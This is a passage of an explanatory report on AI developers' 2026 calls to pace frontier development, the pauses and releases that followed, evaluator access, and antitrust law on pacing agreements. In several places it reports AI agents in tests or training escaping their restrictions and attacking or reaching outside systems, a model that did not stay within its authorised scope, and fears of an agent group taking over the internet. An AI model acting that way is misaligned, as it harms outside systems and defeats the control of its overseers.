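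Companies outside the Forum can still affect its members' safety promises. Under OpenAI's clause, a single developer that releases a dangerous model with poor safeguards can give OpenAI grounds to lower its own. Under Anthropic's, a single relevant competitor with doubtful safety measures is enough to prevent the promise to match from taking effect. Neither clause makes an exception for non-members, so one outside company could release both OpenAI and Anthropic from their promises even if all six Forum members trusted each other completely.

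## What the developers did after calling for a slower pace in 2026

Between July and November 2026, senior people at most of the leading American developers said publicly that AI development needed to slow down, or might soon need to. In the same months, their companies paused some training, delayed some models and released several others. The order of these events helps show which slowdowns could have been responses to a rival and which had other causes.

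### The July letter

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on July 28. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, rather than pause.

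The employees signed as individuals, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had already called on June 4 for a globally coordinated way to pause. Neither company offered to slow down alone, which the signatories blamed on "intense competitive pressure". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but the letter fits the assurance game equally well.

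### Amodei's essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of agents might do when its aims differ from its developer's. He feared a more capable group could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

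Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company, with roughly an employee's access, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he compared a possible speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT arms treaties and thought it was just about possible. The number of nuclear weapons grew considerably under SALT, so it is not an encouraging model.

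Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae pointed out that evaluators let others see what Anthropic is doing but don't slow it down. Amodei thought parts of the second step would be legally difficult without the government's support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that in the meantime he wanted developers to set voluntary standards together, and expected this to go better once evaluators could check them.

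Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for several weeks and would also give evaluators employee-like access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis expressed support soon afterwards (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

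Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Altman and Musk had not endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A developer that did so would look slower to its customers while its research continued at full speed. That would not address Amodei's first concern, AI systems that developers use internally to build better ones.

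Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed more openly. On September 15 he implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### The White House Accord

According to Alberto, Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But on September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

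The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also sets no limit on speed, the most important omission in Gan's model. This makes the Accord shallow on pacing, in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms. Meta could therefore sign the same document as Anthropic, although Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown and Amodei thought one was urgent.

### What set off each slowdown

Most of the developers' pauses were responses to incidents in which AI agents in tests or training escaped their restrictions and reached or attacked outside systems. The table lists each slowdown, what came before it, and what rivals did.

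| Period in 2026 | Who slowed down | What came before | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 | Restrictions by the American government | Both slowed under the same pressure |
| Late July and August | OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic paused some riskier training environments | Incidents at both companies | Both slowed, each after incidents of its own |
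| September | OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own incidents and test results | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
| November onwards | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei | Google continued to release models, and OpenAI proposed limits on capability |

The government caused the clearest joint slowdown. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls. Officials then judged that GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that had led them to restrict Anthropic, and OpenAI had to release it in restricted tiers. Neither company needed to trust the other, because the same officials were restricting both.

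OpenAI's summer pause followed its own incident, the Hugging Face attack. Altman said, in interviews either with Axios and other reporters or cited by Axios, that the attack had forced the company to stop training for a time. In August OpenAI announced a further pause on some work. Siegler (2026) noticed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the company was already calling this "pacing" more than three weeks before Amodei's essay. When Altman endorsed pacing in September, he was partly describing what OpenAI had been doing.

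Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had its own reasons to stop, because it had experienced incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack but less serious. But Amodei also argued that every developer should act as if that attack had happened to it, so OpenAI's public account of the attack may have made Anthropic more cautious. That would be an effect of communication, although OpenAI was reporting an accident and did not promise to slow down.

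OpenAI's September pause looks more like a response to Amodei, because it began less than two weeks after Altman agreed with him. However, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report linking the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent in training got access to a public chatbot. Altman's public support for pacing might have made a long pause easier to approve, but the incidents are enough to explain it.

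OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few customers would want one that takes actions they haven't authorised.

In late November OpenAI said it had chosen to pause in September despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. By the time it said this, it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for more than two months, and all three companies had signed the Accord. Those channels apparently hadn't given OpenAI the assurance that a player in the assurance game needs. But OpenAI was arguing for common standards at the time, so it had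 a reason to stress how little it knew about other developers' standards.

### The delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay is the best candidate for restraint that was not forced by an accident or an official. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as denying that any incident had prompted the delay.

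Anthropic also reassigned staff, which is harder to reverse than a schedule change. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that make models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. With fewer people on the next model, Anthropic would find it harder to make up the lost weeks, although its smaller internal research projects continued.

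Altman's reply and OpenAI's second pause both came before Anthropic disclosed the delay, so either may have influenced it. A company loses less by waiting when its closest competitor has stopped training its best models. But that would be a response to OpenAI's conduct rather than to a message, and Anthropic could have read about the pause in the news without any contact between the companies. Amodei's own essay might have mattered more, because Anthropic would have looked foolish if it had told the whole industry to slow down and then started its next big training run on schedule.

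Anthropic had also shown restraint before the calls for pacing. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Although holding back a finished model is different from delaying the training of a new one, the earlier and longer delay suggests that Anthropic might have waited in November even if no one had agreed with Amodei.

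### Models that came out in the same weeks

The developers kept releasing new models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and released GPT-6.1 Sol in the same period. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, initially with restricted access, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced even more powerful models after its September pause.

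The autumn releases show that none of these companies treated its support for pacing as a reason to keep a finished product off the market. They don't show that the support was insincere, because a company that releases a model in September has done most of the training earlier, and Amodei had written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. If Anthropic's delay affects release dates, the effect will probably appear in 2027.

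Anthropic's announced pause on releases is harder to interpret. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes his complaint about "costly delays". But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The pause may have started after that, or the company may not count an update as a new model. If updates are exempt, Anthropic could keep improving its products for some time without violating the pause.

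### Why the dates don't settle the question

Outsiders could not check these delays because only the company involved knew its original plan. The blog Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw Anthropic's original November date or will see the day training begins, though it accepts that the company moved something. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its investor prospectus, filed on October 26. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal trouble, which makes the disclosure more credible than a statement made without that risk.

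The companies' accounts of their own motives are also suspect. Consumers are suing several of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down, so each has a legal reason to describe its pauses as its own decision, even if it paused because a competitor promised to do the same.

Some of the August pauses could also have come up in the private talks that Chris Lehane described, and Altman may have known what Amodei was going to write.

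The July scare is a bigger difficulty, because there is no similar group of developers that had the scare but never talked to compare these developers with. Siegler lists other explanations for the August lull, including companies cutting their spending before going public and running short of computing power. Evidence from a single autumn isn't enough to separate these causes, but it does count against a simple version of the constraint view, in which one leader calls for a slowdown, the others agree, and all of them visibly slow down soon after.

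### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The promise about evaluators is the one a rival most clearly copied. Altman repeated Amodei's phrase "employee-like access" on the day the essay appeared, and the Accord later supported independent evaluation too. On October 15, less than five weeks after the essay, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks and company computers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models.

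Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR can object publicly if it thinks a removal was unjustified. These terms took some bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

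Evaluators can't see the models' design, partly because they may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic can't see the team's work. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.

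In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times. Rivals could use that report to judge Anthropic's pace, which is the kind of arrangement Fudenberg and Koh proposed. But it supports mutual pacing only if each side can see the other's pace, so OpenAI's evaluators would have to report on the same things.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but thinks that neither has given them the full access it promised. Even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide and finds outsiders expensive and annoying. This fits the reflection view fairly well, because the companies kept the parts of the promise that were easiest for them.

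In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a different explanation of how such practices spread. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Other companies nearly always become more interested in that practice, he says, once a few candidates have done this. If he is right, OpenAI might admit evaluators to avoid losing researchers, without any agreement between the two companies. thezvi worries that some candidates say what Anthropic wants to hear, which would give the rivals a false idea of what researchers care about.

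Evaluators are also the most visible step towards carrying out the Accord, but Anthropic's promise of evaluators came 17 days before it signed. The other known step is the signatories' decision to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. Neither step has limited any developer's pace.

### Fourteen days alone, ninety days together

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer.

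The rule delays a developer by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model would make capability research 20 percent faster. In 14 days without it, Anthropic would lose the equivalent of 2.8 days' work at the old speed, which it could make up in about 2.3 days with the new model. A 90-day wait would set it back by 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days, so the rule slows a developer most when a model is most useful for building its successor.

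Anthropic says it would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days, instead of 14, if the law required its rivals to wait too. The difference gives a rough idea of how much its restraint depends on them. This fits the assurance game, though a developer in the prisoners' dilemma would also want such a law. Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as a trial and may extend it. An extension after a rival adopted the same rule, but before any law required it, would be much better evidence that the two were responding to each other.

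The waiting period was one of five principles Amodei proposed for legislation. The others cover risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that become stricter as models become more capable. He wants public agencies to be able to block a model's training or release.

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But he and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would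 happen to a developer that broke the rules (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts the next word of a text. It published the record of its own models' scores, although these are commercially sensitive. This comes closer to giving up an advantage than anything the Frontier Model Forum has reported about its members. The figures have limited value for now, because OpenAI's chief scientist admits that they are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify them. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. At the end of November, the two leading developers partly agreed on what to measure, but they had not agreed on a speed limit and disagreed about whether companies or the law should set one.

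### Who was ahead

Five days after Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. The company had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. The call for restraint therefore came from one of the leaders both in June, when Anthropic first asked for a way to pause, and in September. OpenAI, the other leader, was the quickest to promise to match it.

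The charge that leaders gain from restraint is older than the essay. In *Anthropic Armageddon*, published in the Washington Examiner on July 24, 2026, the technology adviser Eric Miller compared Amodei's proposals to letting established drug companies write the approval rules for generics. He argued that a ten-person start-up can't afford the independent tests and compliance staff that a rich company can. Amodei's November principles would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so they would exempt most start-ups but still cover a company about to catch the leaders.

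Even a rule that treats everyone equally can help the leading company. Suppose Alder is three months ahead of Birch and both slow to half speed. Birch now needs six months to reach the point where Alder is today, so Alder has twice as long to sell the better model. If Alder instead pauses alone for six weeks, it loses about half its lead. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

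The charge therefore applies more to the law Amodei wants than to the delay Anthropic imposed on itself. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

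Zuckerberg opposed pacing, but Musk and Hassabis supported it, although all three men's companies trailed Anthropic and OpenAI. A company's position in the race therefore doesn't explain its stance alone. Musk and Hassabis gave up little by supporting pacing, however, because Musk expected research to continue and Google went on releasing models.

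## How antitrust law limits the channels and tells agreement from parallel conduct

Antitrust law limits what rival developers may agree on and tell each other through their coordination channels. It also gives courts a method for deciding whether companies that behaved alike did so because they had agreed to. The dates of the 2026 slowdowns left a similar question open.

### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

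Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires an agreement between separate companies. Two developers may violate Section 1 by agreeing to test their models for twelve weeks before release, but a developer that decides to do so alone does not, even if its customers have to wait longer for a better product.

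Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so once the plaintiff proves the agreement, the court won't consider any justification. Price fixing is the standard example. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models would be breaking the law even if they spent all the extra money on safety research.

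Agreements to limit output are usually per se illegal too. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on the quantity, quality or pace of production. Subscribers pay partly for future improvements, so an agreement to slow them might harm subscribers even if prices stayed the same.

The Supreme Court has been unsympathetic to arguments like the one the developers would make, that they were preventing a disaster. In 1978 it ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court called this justification "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In 1990 it also ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised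 their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve their clients' defence, but the Court found the boycott illegal per se.

Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. The difference from the engineers' case is smaller than it seems, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

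A court might instead decide that it knows too little about pacing agreements to condemn them without a closer look. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against a college association's limit on televised football games, but only after analyzing the limit under the rule of reason. It used that test because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some rules.

How antitrust law treats a pause depends largely on how the developers arrange it. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has made them safe. Felstead assessed the four versions they proposed.

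| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, with each developer deciding for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells everyone when a model fails | In between, because one developer's failure still stops another's work |
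| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None for developers that obey it |

An older promise by OpenAI shows how easily a company can move from acting alone to making an agreement. Its charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing. But the rival would presumably have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement that takes one of them out of the market.

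Government support doesn't necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case that Holland & Knight cite for the per se rule, oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high, and argued that officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. AI developers could likewise be denied immunity if they agreed on a speed limit at a White House meeting, although the Accord they signed in September contains no such limit.

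### What rivals can share with less risk

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. Two developers can probe each other's models for weaknesses, report accidents or design a common test, and each may end up with a better product. These activities don't reveal when either developer will release its next model or what it will charge.

The risk rises when rivals share their plans. A company that knows its competitors' release dates and prices can adjust its own without anyone proposing a deal. The Sugar Institute's openly announced terms worked this way.

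The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyberattack, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges about weaknesses and threats are partly of this kind, though the Act has no specific provision for biological weapons or AI systems that escape their developers' control.

Unreleased models are a harder case because a developer that tests a rival's next model for dangerous abilities also learns how good the model is and roughly when it will be ready. OpenAI and Anthropic used only public models in their 2025 pilot. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have done so because they feared regulators. If so, the law prevented the access that would have given the best evidence of whether joint testing delays releases.

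So the safest information to share is also the least likely to affect competitive conduct. Fudenberg and Koh's proposed remedy is to reveal internal progress before release, but a careful lawyer would want to keep that information confidential.

Placing evaluators inside the companies avoids part of the antitrust risk. Holland & Knight point out that a developer can admit them without coordinating with a competitor, as Anthropic did. The risk would be greater if two developers agreed to use the evaluators' reports to determine when both had to stop.

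### Joint research and the missing guidelines

Congress has long worried that antitrust law discourages useful joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which it passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. A venture that wins in court may also recover its legal costs.

If a venture that has notified the government loses an antitrust case, it can limit what it owes to the actual damages, rather than the usual three times that amount. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made it worth 5 percent less for six months. The subscribers lost $60 million, so the companies would ordinarily owe $180 million, but only $60 million under the Act.

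The Act covers experiments, tests and the exchange of research findings, which would include much of the developers' safety work. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products, as well as exchanges about prices or sales that the research doesn't require. Felstead concludes that the Act may not cover a development pause. Its main protection also applies only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding might not qualify.

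The Act also protects standards organisations, which could help the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. However, the Act's definition of such an organisation excludes the companies that take part in it, so the three companies could be unprotected even if the body is covered.

For other kinds of cooperation, companies used to rely on guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful. One covered rivals with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it.

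Even the old guidelines would have offered the leading developers little certainty. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set up a joint research programme, Meta and xAI would be the only other main American frontier developers. The programme would qualify only if the agencies also counted another developer, such as DeepSeek in China.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the Commission's chair, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into replacements and took comments until May. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a mid-2026 newsletter article, reported that they had not yet issued any. One think tank had asked them for a research safety zone of up to 25 percent of a market, which would still be too small to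 cover the leading developers.

### Felstead's proposals and the objections

Felstead wants Congress to extend the research Act to safety pauses. Developers could restrict output if they showed that this reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. They would have to follow an open, time-limited process that was subject to review.

He also supports a separate exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modelled on the cybersecurity law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill to create such an exemption, which would still let the two agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. New guidelines could meanwhile include a safe harbour for safety research, within which companies would know they won't face enforcement. Developers could also ask the Department of Justice whether it would object to a particular plan.

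Felstead admits that Congress is unlikely to act soon and that guidelines are only a partial substitute for legislation. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue regardless of what the federal agencies say, and a new administration can reverse the agencies' position. A letter of comfort from the Department would have the same weaknesses.

*The “Safety” Cartel* raises the more basic objection that developers compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety. A company that helps set the safety threshold for a type of model also influences when a competitor can release one. The article's example is Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic created to look for security flaws in important infrastructure. Members get access to a Mythos model that other companies can't use. An antitrust exemption for safety work could make it harder for excluded rivals to challenge such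 arrangements.

Felstead proposes keeping any exemption narrow. This should work fairly well for warnings about flaws, which a court can examine one at a time. A narrow exemption is harder to apply to pauses, because the developers that want a pause will usually have the best evidence about whether a capability is dangerous and may also benefit commercially from the delay. An independent reviewer would need access to that evidence and enough expertise to dispute the companies' interpretation of it.

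### How courts tell agreement from parallel conduct

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to. Two petrol stations on the same road may raise prices on the same morning because crude oil has become more expensive, or because one owner saw the other's new sign. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is legal by itself. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat it as a violation even when a few large companies deliberately follow each other.

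In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court considered what customers must allege for such a case to proceed. Telephone and internet subscribers had accused America's regional phone companies of agreeing to obstruct new competitors and stay out of each other's territories. The companies had obstructed competitors and stayed out of each other's territories, but the Court thought each had its own reason to resist newcomers, and that former local monopolies might well prefer to stay where they were. It dismissed the complaint because the alleged facts were consistent with an agreement but didn't plausibly suggest one.

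The subscribers had quoted one chief executive's public remark that competing in a neighbouring territory might earn "a quick dollar" but wouldn't be right. Neither this remark nor the companies' membership of the same trade associations was enough.

If a complaint survives this stage, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question witnesses. A judge may then have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers claimed that Japanese rivals had conspired for about twenty years to sell at a loss in the United States and drive them out. The Supreme Court said the plaintiffs needed evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies had acted independently. It also required stronger evidence than usual because the alleged plan made little economic sense. The Japanese companies would have lost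 money for two decades without getting close to a monopoly that would let them recover their losses.

An agreement among AI developers to slow down would make more economic sense, because they could all save money on computing power and reduce a shared danger. Developers accused of such an agreement could reply that it would work only if Meta and the Chinese developers slowed down too, since those companies would otherwise take their customers.

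Companies rarely write down illegal agreements, so courts look for "plus factors", facts beyond parallel conduct that suggest an agreement. Judges have no fixed list of these factors, but three common ones are actions that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, an opportunity to conspire, and communications that look like an exchange of promises.

All three appeared in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on rival cinemas and forbid double bills. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew that the others had received the same request. A distributor that complied alone would have risked losing business, but all of them could profit if they complied together. They mostly complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof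 that the distributors had spoken to each other.

An essay that asks every developer to slow down resembles that letter, but an invitation isn't an agreement unless the recipients act on it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

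Plus factors can also be enough to start a case but not to win it. In 2010 a federal appeals court allowed customers to sue four mobile phone companies that had changed the way they charged for text messages and then sharply raised their prices. The companies had met in a trade association and exchanged price information. In 2015, after the customers had obtained internal documents, the same court ruled against them. The documents included an email in which an employee called a price rise collusive, but the court thought the companies might simply have followed each other.

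### What the legal method has in common with the constraint view

A plaintiff who looks for actions against a company's own interest does much the same thing as someone testing the constraint view. Suppose Alder is losing customers and would normally cut its testing to three weeks, but after talking to Birch it keeps testing for six. The plaintiff can argue that Alder expected Birch to do the same, and a supporter of the constraint view can argue that the talks changed Alder's conduct. Both must show what Alder would have done otherwise, and both fail if it had another good reason to wait.

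Danger can give a developer its own reason to slow down. If the risk is high enough for a leader to gain by slowing down alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, its delay is not evidence that it made an agreement with rivals or that talking to them changed its conduct. Shared ownership is another possible reason. *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

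A court can find an agreement illegal even if it had no effect, because in a criminal case the agreement itself is the offence. If Alder and Birch promise each other six weeks of testing that both had already planned, the reflection view is right that the promise didn't change their conduct, but they may still have broken the law. Customers seeking damages would have to show that they lost something.

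A channel can also affect conduct without an agreement. Alder might read an evaluator's public report that Birch is developing its models slowly and decide that it has time to be careful too. The report would have changed Alder's conduct, but a court would probably call this an independent decision. A verdict for the companies would therefore not settle whether the constraint view is correct.

Unlike outside researchers, courts can order a company to hand over its documents. These could show whether managers delayed a model after discussing a rival's promise or had already chosen the later date.

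### The class action of September 2026

On September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay and rival executives endorsed it, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the renamed xAI) and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they accuse the companies of publicly agreeing to slow down together.

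According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the essay and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, all of which they date to September 12. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also rely on the employees' July 28 statement. The statement's reference to competitive pressure helps them argue that a developer would slow down only if its rivals did too.

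The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual responsibility with joint restraint. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That claim closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

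The executives had anticipated the legal problem. Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". He was referring to starting work that would give others confidence in OpenAI's safety, which the company could do alone, but a plaintiff could still quote the sentence as a sign that OpenAI was ready to coordinate without an exemption.

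The table applies the three plus factors to public events in 2026. Some of the events happened after the plaintiffs sued, so they could appear only in later filings.

| Plus factor | Evidence for an agreement | Explanation without one |
|---|---|---|
| Action against self-interest | Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI said its September pause put it at a disadvantage | Anthropic had held back Mythos before the essay, and OpenAI had just had security incidents |
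| Opportunity to conspire | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind held private safety talks for weeks | Companies can meet about safety without discussing their speed |
| Communications | Rival executives endorsed pacing in public, most of them within hours | Nobody said which models to delay or for how long |

The communications are stronger evidence than the phone executive's remark in *Twombly*, because the AI executives were answering a proposal to act together. But the conduct is weaker evidence than in *Interstate Circuit*, where the distributors mostly complied with the letter, because Anthropic and Google announced new models later in September. The plaintiffs may do better if internal documents show that the private talks covered training schedules, but they first have to persuade the judge that their complaint plausibly suggests an agreement.

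The four companies didn't immediately respond to reporters. SpaceXAI later tried to separate itself from the case and rely on arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision concerns how the case will proceed, and the press doesn't seem to have reported a ruling on whether the companies agreed to anything.

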